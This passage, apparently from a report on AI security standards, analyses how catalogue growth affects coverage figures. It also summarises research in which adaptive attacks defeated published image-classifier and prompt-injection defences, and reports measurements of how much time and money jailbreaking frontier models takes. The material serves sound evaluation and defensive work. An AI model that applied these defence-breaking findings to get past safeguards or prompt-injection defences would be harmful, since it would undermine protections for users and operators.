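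The total also depends on whether retired entries count. *AutoSUT* (2026), a study of how well ATT&CK's data supports simulated attacks, found 835 techniques and sub-techniques in the raw file for version 18.1 of Enterprise, of which 691 were active. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which links software flaws to catalogue entries, converted older identifiers to a single version because MITRE sometimes replaces one entry with another. A small net increase, like the nine entries in 2026, can therefore result from a larger number of additions and removals.

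### Editions of NIST's taxonomy

NIST revises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in whole editions, so its history consists of rearrangements more than additions to a list.

| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First draft | Proposed common terms and categories |
| March 2023 | Draft of AI 100-2 | Replaced the 2019 draft |
| January 2024 | AI 100-2, 2023 edition | Final version of the 2023 draft |
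| March 2025 | AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Updated and restructured the section on generative AI |
| November 2026 | Draft of SP 2400-102 | Moved the taxonomy to a new series of publications |

The draft from NIST (2019) was meant as a step towards securing AI, particularly machine learning, against deliberate manipulation. More than three years passed before NIST replaced it. The January 2024 edition came with a warning, reported by SecurityWeek, that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems. NIST revised the report 14 months later, in March 2025, and listed the reworked section on generative AI among the changes.

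The latest draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", following an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The change affects keyword searches and automatic comparisons of editions, but it doesn't mean there is a new kind of system or attack.

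The draft still classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Many new attacks fit its existing categories. Another way to poison training data, for example, would not necessarily change the taxonomy. The time between editions, 20 months in the latest case, therefore reflects NIST's publishing schedule more than the pace of new attacks.

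### OWASP's top-ten lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the risks it considers most important. It released its first top ten for applications built on language models in August 2023 and a revised list, labelled 2025, in November 2024.

OWASP then turned to agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' own agents by risk, dates OWASP's first guide to agent threats to February 2025 and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications to 9 December 2025. The list is labelled 2026, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* still cited it that September. MITRE published its first large set of agent techniques between OWASP's guide and its Top 10, also in 2025.

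The OWASP Top 10 always has ten items, so its length can't be used to measure growth. OWASP has to remove, merge or broaden an item whenever it adds another, and a risk may drop off the list while attackers are exploiting it as much as before. If a standard refers to "the OWASP Top 10" without a date, what the standard covers can also change when OWASP revises the list, even if the standard's text stays the same.

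## What catalogue growth says about lost coverage

ATLAS grew from 112 entries in September 2025 to about 170 in May 2026. It is tempting to conclude that a standard published in September 2025 had lost about a third of its value eight months later. The argument goes like this:

1. A standard addresses the attack techniques known when its authors wrote it.
2. Catalogues add new techniques as people invent them.
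3. The standard's controls do not address the new techniques.
4. The standard therefore protects less as the catalogue grows.

### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of catalogued techniques that at least one of a standard's controls addresses. At time t it is:

C(t) = entries addressed ÷ entries listed at time t

Suppose a standard addressed all 112 ATLAS entries of September 2025 and none of those added since. Its coverage in May 2026 would be 112/170, or 66%. The same calculation for other dates and for Enterprise, the main part of ATT&CK, gives:

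| Standard addresses every entry in | Entries then | Entries later | Coverage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, June 2021 | 47 | 170 (May 2026) | 28% |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | 112 | 170 (May 2026) | 66% |
| ATLAS, November 2025 | 140 | 170 (May 2026) | 82% |
| ATT&CK Enterprise, April 2021 | 552 | 706 (October 2026) | 78% |

On these assumptions, coverage halves each time the catalogue doubles, so the half-life of coverage equals the catalogue's doubling time. For ATLAS, the doubling time was 3.4 years up to September 2025, then 13 months based on growth over the next eight months. For ATT&CK Enterprise, it is about 15 years. These half-lives don't measure loss of effectiveness, because C(t) doesn't include how often attacks succeed.

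### Growth without new attacks

Part of ATLAS's growth came from the Secure AI project, for which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) asked companies for technical expertise, funding and data on AI incidents. If the companies had funded half as much work, ATLAS would probably be smaller, and the standard in the example would cover a larger share of it, even though the attackers would be the same. The project also aimed to align ATLAS with the current version of ATT&CK. This alignment can add entries for techniques that defenders of ordinary computers have known for years.

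Editors can also change coverage by dividing entries more finely, even when attackers have learned nothing new. Suppose a standard addresses 60 of 100 entries, and the editors then add ten sub-techniques under one of them. Coverage rises to 70/110, or 64%, if the standard addresses that entry and all its new sub-techniques, and falls to 60/110, or 55%, if it addresses none of them.

There is no natural number of techniques into which to divide attacks on AI. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. MITRE's ATLAS had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques at about the same time. An evaluator who counts only techniques could get a very different coverage figure from each catalogue for the same standard.

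Regrouping entries can have a similar effect. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic in two, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15. Some evaluators calculate coverage for each tactic and then take the average. If a standard addresses 40% of the defense evasion techniques and 70% of the techniques in every other tactic, its average before the split is 68%. If it addresses 40% of the techniques in each of the two new tactics, its average after the split is 66%.

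### Old controls and new techniques

A control can stop a technique invented after it was written. A limit on login attempts, for instance, hinders new ways of guessing passwords as well as old ones. How often this happens depends on how broad the controls are.

Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, compared 298 controls in NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, with the 188 techniques that ATT&CK then listed. They used an existing mapping by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose analysts had looked for controls that matched ATT&CK's advice on mitigating each technique. Only 101 of the controls addressed any technique, and 53 techniques had no control. Even this large set therefore covered only 135 of the 188 techniques (72%), well short of the full starting coverage in the ATLAS example. The 53 unaddressed techniques mostly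 help attackers get past defences or learn about the systems they have entered.

Rahman and Williams also found that 20 controls address 134 of the 135 techniques that the whole set addresses. Controls this broad will probably address many new techniques too, but the study used a single snapshot, so it didn't test any techniques that MITRE added later. They published their data and code so that others can repeat the analysis with newer versions. Someone could check how many of the techniques added since 2022 are addressed by the same controls, which would be much better evidence than the controls' breadth.

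The 72% is also generous, because Rahman and Williams gave credit for any help in detecting a technique, protecting against it or recovering from it. The mapping doesn't distinguish between a control that fully stops a technique and one that only helps, or between a control that is sufficient alone and one that needs others. Controls also work only where organizations implement them. The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, with ransomware needed no new technique, because they logged in with a password that had already been compromised. Rahman and Williams call this a violation of a NIST control on managing passwords.

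To allow for old controls that stop new techniques, let A be the number of entries the standard addressed at publication, N the number the catalogue listed then, n the number added since, and s the share of the added entries that the existing controls address. If the editors remove nothing:

C(t) = (A + s × n) ÷ (N + n)

For ATLAS, N is 112 and n is 58. The table compares a standard that addressed all 112 entries with one that addressed 81 of them (72%).

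| Share of new entries addressed (s) | Coverage if A = 112 | Coverage if A = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% | 65% |
| 72% | 91% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

Coverage falls only if the standard addresses a smaller share of the new entries than of the old ones. The standard that started at 72% stays there if it also addresses 72% of the new entries, however many there are.

For attacks on AI, s is probably lower than 72%. Rahman and Williams studied techniques that target conventional computers, for which defenders have had decades to develop controls. Some recent ATLAS entries closely resemble conventional attacks, but others don't. A firewall rule that blocks unapproved outbound connections can hinder an attacker who uses an agent's tools to send data out, but it does little against one who corrupts the agent's memory so that the agent gives bad advice.

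### Weighting entries by maturity and use

C(t) treats a technique that worked once in a laboratory as equal to one that criminals use every day. An evaluator can instead give each entry a weight and calculate:

Weighted coverage = total weight of addressed entries ÷ total weight of all entries

An evaluator could base the weights on MITRE's maturity labels. In the following example, a standard addresses all 112 older entries and none of the 58 newer ones. The weights and the number of entries under each label are invented, but an evaluator could take the real counts from the ATLAS data file.

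| Label | Weight | Older entries | Newer entries, few in use | Newer entries, many in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 1 | 40 | 8 | 30 |
| Demonstrated | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Feasible | 0.1 | 22 | 10 | 8 |

Weighted coverage is 70% if attackers use few of the newer techniques and 62% if they use many. If the evaluator counts only realized techniques, the figures are 83% and 57%. The unweighted figure is 66% in both cases, so weighting can raise the result here by up to 17 percentage points or lower it by up to 9. Maturity weights also tend to favour old standards, because there has been less time for incidents involving the newer techniques to come to light.

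Data on what attackers do could supply better weights, but such data are scarce. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using its AI model Claude in malicious cyber activity. They matched each account's behaviour to ATT&CK. Four of the techniques show how much use can vary:

| Technique | Accounts that used Claude for it |
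|---|---|
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Using remote services to move between machines | At most 1.3% |

A standard that addresses three of these four techniques has an unweighted coverage of 75%. Weighted by use, its coverage is 99% if it omits remote services and 63% if it omits obfuscation. But weighting by use alone gives almost no weight to remote services, which were among the techniques that the highest-risk accounts used three to five times as often as other accounts did.

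Rahman and Williams try to account for this by multiplying a technique's likelihood by its severity. Likelihood is the fraction of 669 known adversaries that use the technique. Of these, 544 are pieces of malware and only 125 are criminal groups, so the figure mostly reflects how many malicious programs include a technique, not how many attacks do. Severity is:

severity = k × e^(−h/8)

Here k is the number of tactics whose techniques adversaries combine with this one, and h is between 0 and 1, with lower values when those combinations are more common. The exponential part therefore never drops below 0.88, and severity is little more than a count of tactics.

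In an example with two criminal groups, the method assigns a risk of 3.76 to running commands through a system's own command interpreter and 0.5 to phishing. A standard that addresses only phishing would cover one of these two entries but 12% of their combined risk. That share seems too low, since attackers often get in by phishing, and stopping it can prevent the rest of the attack.

Weighting techniques by use may not matter much when the set of controls is broad. The 20 controls address 71% of all techniques in the study and, for 98% of the adversaries, an average of 72% of the techniques each one uses.

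### From coverage to protection

Attackers usually need several techniques for one attack, so a standard can stop the attack without addressing all of them. Rahman and Williams give an example with five techniques and four attackers. One control addresses two of the five techniques (40%), but it addresses an average of 62.5% of the techniques each attacker uses. For three of the four attackers, it addresses at least one technique.

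Suppose an attack requires five techniques in a row, a standard reliably blocks the ones it addresses, and blocking any of them ends the attack. If attackers choose techniques at random, a standard with 72% coverage stops 1 − 0.28^5, or 99.8%, of attacks. If its coverage falls by a third, to 48%, it still stops 96%.

The result is very different if attackers know the standard and choose techniques it doesn't address. A standard with 95% coverage then doesn't stop anyone who can build a complete attack from the remaining 5%. One new technique could supply the step they lack, and effectiveness would collapse while coverage barely changed. The effect of a new technique therefore depends on which other techniques it works with, which a count of catalogue entries doesn't measure.

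### Attacks missing from the catalogues

The calculations so far treat the catalogue as a complete list of attacks. Besides adversarial fine-tuning, Kiribuchi and colleagues found four kinds of attack in 2025 that ATLAS didn't show:

- Attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces a hidden characteristic of a person whose data trained the model.
- Property inference, which reveals something about the training data as a whole.
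- Prompt stealing, which recovers the instructions behind a model's output.
- Rowhammer attacks, which exploit electrical interference in memory chips to alter stored data.

ATLAS has grown considerably since then and may have filled some of these gaps. If 30 unlisted techniques existed in May 2026 and the standard in the first example addressed none of them, its coverage of all 200 techniques would be 56%, not 66%. If MITRE later added those 30 techniques, measured coverage would drop. Under the definition of decay, the missing coverage would still count as a gap present at publication if attackers could already use the techniques by then.

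Other catalogues have different gaps. NIST's 2025 taxonomy had no entry for code injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model file, but ATLAS did. Kiribuchi and colleagues also found overlaps in NIST's taxonomy. Indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives. Model poisoning has three identifiers, so a standard that addresses it could get credit three times.

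Chang and colleagues rate ATLAS as having no coverage of multi-agent systems and tools, or of models that handle several types of data. The first rating looks too harsh, because MITRE had added the first large set of agent techniques to ATLAS three months earlier. Cisco chose the seven categories used in the comparison, and its framework is the only one to get a full "yes" in all of them.

### Technique counts and dangerous attackers

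The study of banned accounts can help check whether attackers who use more techniques are more dangerous. It covers people who used AI to attack others, not attacks on AI systems. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the help they got from the model, and the actual or potential impact.

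The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in the scores. Where attackers used AI was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines inside a network averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

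The account with the highest score, the maximum of 100, belonged to a state-sponsored group that had used Claude to spy on targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The group had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence and decide what to do next, with people stepping in at only a few points.

Over the year, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Better detection of dangerous accounts may explain part of the rise. The scores measure how concerning Anthropic found an account, not how often its attacks succeeded, and the data cover only the use of one company's models. Anthropic also included only accounts it knew enough about to map, so they may not be typical even of those it banned. Still, if danger can rise this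 much while the number of techniques stays the same, an evaluator who tracks only that number could easily miss the change.

Every observation fitted somewhere in ATT&CK version 18, which Guru and colleagues used, but that version had no identifier for an AI agent that runs a whole attack or changes course without human direction. A standard could have addressed every technique in that version and still have been weak against such an agent. For example, a control that requires staff to respond to an alert within an hour works against a person who needs a day to get from the first machine to the valuable data, but not against an agent that needs ten minutes. Both attackers use the same techniques, so C(t) stays at 100% while effectiveness falls.

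Part of this gap may have closed when MITRE added new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. These additions lower the measured coverage of older standards, but they came months after Anthropic had seen attackers working this way.

### Covering a technique and covering its implementations

Companies often display their coverage of ATT&CK as a heatmap, a grid in which a technique turns green if they have some defence against it. Feffer (2026) points out in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can show the same green cell even if one recognises most ways of carrying out the technique and the other recognises only one.

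Feffer's team at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls each of these ways an implementation if it differs in how the attack proceeds and what it does to the system. Changing only a file name doesn't count. For example, one ATT&CK sub-technique is scheduling a task on a Windows computer to run the attacker's program later. An attacker can do this with a scripting tool, with a built-in command or by editing the system's settings directly, and each method leaves different traces.

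If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's detection rules can observe two, its implementation coverage is 25%, but a heatmap would show the technique as covered. The team also scores each rule for robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to evade, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one file name may be precise but is easy to evade, while a rule that reacts to every scheduled task is harder to evade but raises constant false alarms.

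The center tested the approach on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the group broke into networks as part of a broad campaign. An earlier government advisory described the group's method as "living off the land", which means using tools already present on the victim's computers. This is likely to be hard to catch with detection rules because administrators use the same tools for ordinary work.

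In the Volt Typhoon case, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in the coverage of implementations, as well as weaknesses in the robustness and precision of Windows detection rules. Suppose a group uses ten techniques with eight implementations each, and a company has one rule per technique, each recognising two of the eight implementations. The company covers all ten techniques but only 20 of the 80 implementations.

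An evaluator could apply the same idea to a standard by asking which implementations its controls would hinder. This can reveal losses that a count of techniques misses. If attackers find two more ways to carry out the technique with eight implementations, coverage drops from 2/8 to 2/10, while the number of entries in ATT&CK stays the same. A slow-growing catalogue is therefore weak evidence that a standard is still effective. The list of implementations is also incomplete, because the team built it from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of tests, which include only methods that somebody has already described.

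### What a count can support

Rapid growth is a good reason to read the new entries and ask which of them the standard's controls would stop. Before anyone has done so, the numbers give only limits on coverage. If the editors have removed none of the entries that the standard addressed, and its controls still address them all, coverage is:

- at least A ÷ (N + n), if the controls address no new entry
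- at most (A + n) ÷ (N + n), if they address every new entry

In May 2026, the standard that addressed all 112 ATLAS entries covers between 66% and 100% of the catalogue. The 66% is the worst case under these assumptions, not an estimate. The standard that started with 81 entries covers between 48% and 82%. Removals can lower the minimum. If MITRE had deleted ten of the 112 addressed entries and added 68 new ones, the total would still be 170, but the first standard's minimum would be 102/170, or 60%.

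Checking a sample of the new entries narrows the range considerably. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of the 58 at random and finds that existing controls address 12 of them. The best estimate of s is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The standard that addressed all 112 older entries would have an estimated coverage of 86%, with a range of 79% to 92%.

Data on use can provide a tighter limit without mapping the new entries. If new techniques make up a share q of all observed uses of catalogued techniques, and the mix of older techniques has stayed the same, coverage weighted by use can't fall below its earlier value multiplied by (1 − q). A standard that began with 72% coverage would still have at least 68% if new techniques accounted for 5% of use, even if they made up a third of the entries. These limits apply only to coverage. Effectiveness could fall much further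 if attackers learned to carry out the older techniques in ways the controls don't stop.

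## How long defences and security tests hold up

A standard can protect systems only while the defences it requires keep working, and assessors notice a failure only if their tests can reveal it. Machine learning offers direct evidence on both, because researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences that had passed their original tests. Most of the defences failed, some within months. Such quick failures suggest that many of the defences had never worked well and that the original tests had missed this.

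### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set is a list of attacks compiled before testing a defence, such as several hundred known jailbreaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Researchers usually do this by trying an attack, watching how the system responds and revising the attack.

Fixed tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they run the same attacks against every product. But they measure the share of listed attacks that a defence stops, while a real attacker needs only one that works. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 150 independent attempts on the same target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. The chance would be lower if the attempts closely resembled one another, and higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

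Fixed tests also become outdated. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several prompt injection defences on a selection of older test cases and on newly written ones. No attack in the older cases succeeded against any configuration, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them all. The effectiveness formula then divides zero by zero, so the older cases cannot distinguish a good defence from no defence.

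On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. The rate was 2.5% with CaMeL, which controls what an agent may do, and 20% with MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions. The proportional reduction in attack success, E, was therefore 0.86 for CaMeL and −0.14 for MELON. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a set of about 40 cases, so a single extra success could account for MELON's negative value. CaMeL also made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks, on which it scored only 27.5%, compared with 90% under PromptArmor, another defence, which let through 7.5% of attacks.

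### Defences for image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences against evasion attacks on image classifiers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted papers on all nine for 2018, and each paper claimed high robustness even against attackers who knew everything about the defence. The retests kept to the limits each paper had set on the attacker, including how much the image could be changed.

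"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes attacks that defeated six defences completely and a seventh partially. Under attack, four of the six classifiers with completely defeated defences got no images right, and the other two got 5% and 9% right. The classifier with the partially defeated defence got 55% right. Some of these figures are for a defence alone, although it was proposed for use with others. All seven defences made it harder for attack software to find harmful changes to an image, but did not eliminate those changes.

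The retest did not overturn the claims for the other two defences, which trained the classifier on examples of attacks. But under attack, they classified only 47% and 15% of images correctly, on a set where an ordinary classifier gets 95% right when not under attack.

Athalye and colleagues presented their results at another conference, ICML, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places three months after ICLR. But their paper was already online in February 2018, before ICLR took place, so the defences had hardly any time to become outdated. The weaknesses were already present at publication, and the original tests had failed to find them.

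A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing such defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". They blamed this largely on the difficulty of testing and set out better methods. Adaptive testing became the norm, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all 13 of the recently published defences they examined, even though the developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single approach would have worked against them all. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the particular defence.

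Methods for checking the tests can fail too. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence was only obstructing the attack software, but warned that the signs might not identify every case. One sign was that allowing bigger changes to the image didn't make attacks more successful. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, reported that researchers had begun to use the five signs as a sufficient test, and that some defences that only obstructed the attack software didn't show them.

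### Defences for language models

Many researchers went back to fixed lists when they turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The first retests gave familiar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published defences.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives their results for automated attacks, and for fixed attacks where they report them.

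| Defence | Approach | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 96–98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
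| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden key reveals tampering | – | Every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs | – | 76–95% |

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Anyone can read a published standard to learn which defences to expect, so the higher figure is more relevant to a defence that a standard requires.

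On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. A laboratory that relies on automated attacks could therefore certify a product that a determined person would get past.

StruQ appeared in February 2024 and MetaSecAlign in July 2025, so they were 20 months and three months old at the retest. Attacks succeeded almost every time against both, so these two cases give no evidence that the older defence had weakened more. Nasr and colleagues also say that they needed no fundamentally new kind of attack. Most of the extra weakness found in the retest was therefore probably present at publication. Some of it may be due to later improvements in attacks, since their search method drew on AlphaEvolve, a 2025 AI system that attackers couldn't have copied when StruQ came out.

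Nasr and colleagues designed the retest to find out whether a strong attacker could beat a defence, not how much effort it would take. They assumed the attacker had ample computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics chips could beat it in a day. They accept that detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks, so the same detector could have an E near zero against their attacks and a high E against someone pasting in an old jailbreak from a forum.

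#### Later retests

Most retests in 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the increase varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most effective attack on each defence. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues had found for the same three defences. The two studies used different attacks and models, which is enough to explain the disagreement.

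*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often overestimate protection. Many of the defences were either insecure or made the agent much less useful. But *APEX* (2026), which introduces a newer defence, tried AutoDojo's adaptive attack on a different model, where it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left that setting out of its results because it put too little pressure on the defences. An assessor who skipped this comparison could have thought the defences were strong when the attack was weak. APEX's own defence had an attack success rate of 0% in the paper's adaptive tests on two benchmarks, but several of the defences in the table once had similar figures.

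A few defences have resisted sustained attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. One attacker invented all of those attacks, so we can't conclude that the true success rate is very likely below 0.02%, as we could from a random sample. The test also covered only the extraction of secrets, and it is much harder to write a filter that recognises a payment to the wrong person than one that looks for a known secret.

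CaMeL and similar systems extend the idea by using fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) called it an open question whether these systems would withstand strong adaptive attacks.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

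This is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much stronger. UK AISI attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into defences, because more capable models were hardly more robust. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The UK government announced a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but the comparison covers two systems and one heavily defended subject, so it does not show that safeguards in general improved that much. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. If the public can download a model, attackers can easily remove many of its safeguards. UK AISI has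 found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The figures also don't measure how long a safeguard lasts, because they compare two different systems. To measure decay, UK AISI would have to attack the second system again later, with its safeguards unchanged. That attack might take far less than seven hours. The attack on the first system took only 10 minutes because the expert used a jailbreak that was already public. If someone published the jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the next attacker might need only minutes, unless the company had fixed the weakness.

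Hours of expert time are a rough measure in other ways, as Davies acknowledges. The experts can have advantages that criminals lack. For one series of tests, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. But counting human hours leaves out work done by machines. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

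The effort needed to break a defence can also be measured in money, which can include both labour and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak in the cheapest subject cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. These prices are for a low-effort attacker who recombines popular techniques. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks could find about ten times as many jailbreaks.

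A model that passes this test can still be vulnerable to other attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI chose the jailbreaks and doesn't say how much effort it would take to find one that works.

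### Security tools on newer code

A required safeguard can lose value when programmers change how they write code, as well as when attackers change their techniques. For example, a secure-development standard may require programmers to use a static analyser, a tool that searches code for flaws without running it. The tool's rules suit the code its developers had in mind, so they may work less well as coding practices change.

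Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested three analysers on 20,000 pieces of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. For each year from 2016 to 2025, they used 1,000 pieces with a known vulnerability and 1,000 in which the developers had fixed one. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one of Semgrep.

Tang and colleagues compared each pair of years using the same projects and the same number of vulnerable and fixed pieces from each, because a simple comparison of 2016 with 2025 would mix the effect of time with differences between projects. They scored the tools by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged pieces that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable pieces that were flagged. The table shows the average change in F1 from the earlier year to the later one.

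| Years apart | Pairs of years | CodeQL, 2024 release | Infer, 2026 release | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.033 | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.050 | +0.018 | +0.012 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.073 | +0.039 | +0.009 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.105 | +0.079 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.138 | +0.067 | +0.006 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.045 | +0.052 | +0.009 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.084 | +0.110 | +0.015 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.122 | +0.168 | +0.038 |
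| 9 | 1 | −0.162 | +0.137 | +0.128 |

The 2024 release of CodeQL did worse on the later code at every interval, but its loss in F1 did not grow steadily. The loss was 0.138 at five years, 0.045 at six and 0.162 at nine, though the nine-year figure comes from a single pair of years and only 12 projects. A constant loss of 0.033 a year would come to 0.30 after nine years, more than the release's overall F1 of 0.21. Infer's 2026 release scored higher on the later code at every interval. Tang and colleagues conclude that the data do not support any general figure for F1 lost per year.

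This study involved no attackers. Each version of a tool stayed the same while the protected system, here the code, changed as programmers adopted new language features or replaced their build software. Most of the code tested with CodeQL's 2024 release was older than the release, so only part of that data shows what happens when code changes after a tool is released. Differences between the results for 2016 and 2020 code show that the tool is sensitive to the age of code, but not that it got worse after 2024.

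The tool may also have offered little protection to begin with. The 2024 release flagged 13.1% of the vulnerable pieces and 13.0% of the fixed ones, so an alert was almost no evidence that the known flaw was present. A lower F1 may just mean fewer alerts. In one project, HAProxy, the F1 of CodeQL's 2021 release fell from a perfect 1 on code from 2019 to 0 on code from 2023, but the tool had probably never found the flaw, because its alerts on the 2019 code were about a file unrelated to the repair.

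Compliance checks could easily miss such problems. Every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% of the cases came with warnings that the tool had failed to read some of the code or had run out of time. A company could therefore show an auditor a complete set of successful scans without having scanned all its code properly. Updating the tool usually helps, but Tang and colleagues cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions in which the tool missed 21 known flaws after a version change, though it had detected them before.

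### What a standard should ask of a test

For defences that face an attacker, a standard should require adaptive attacks by people who know how the defence works. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives the attacker the system's rules and measures how many ordinary tasks the system still completes. Without the second measurement, a product could pass by refusing nearly everything. Assessors should include human attackers where resources allow, and check that the adaptive attack beats a fixed list of attacks when both are run against an undefended system.

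Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks. A standard could require both kinds of test, with separate results for each, so that a high score on the old attacks doesn't hide a poor one on the new attacks.

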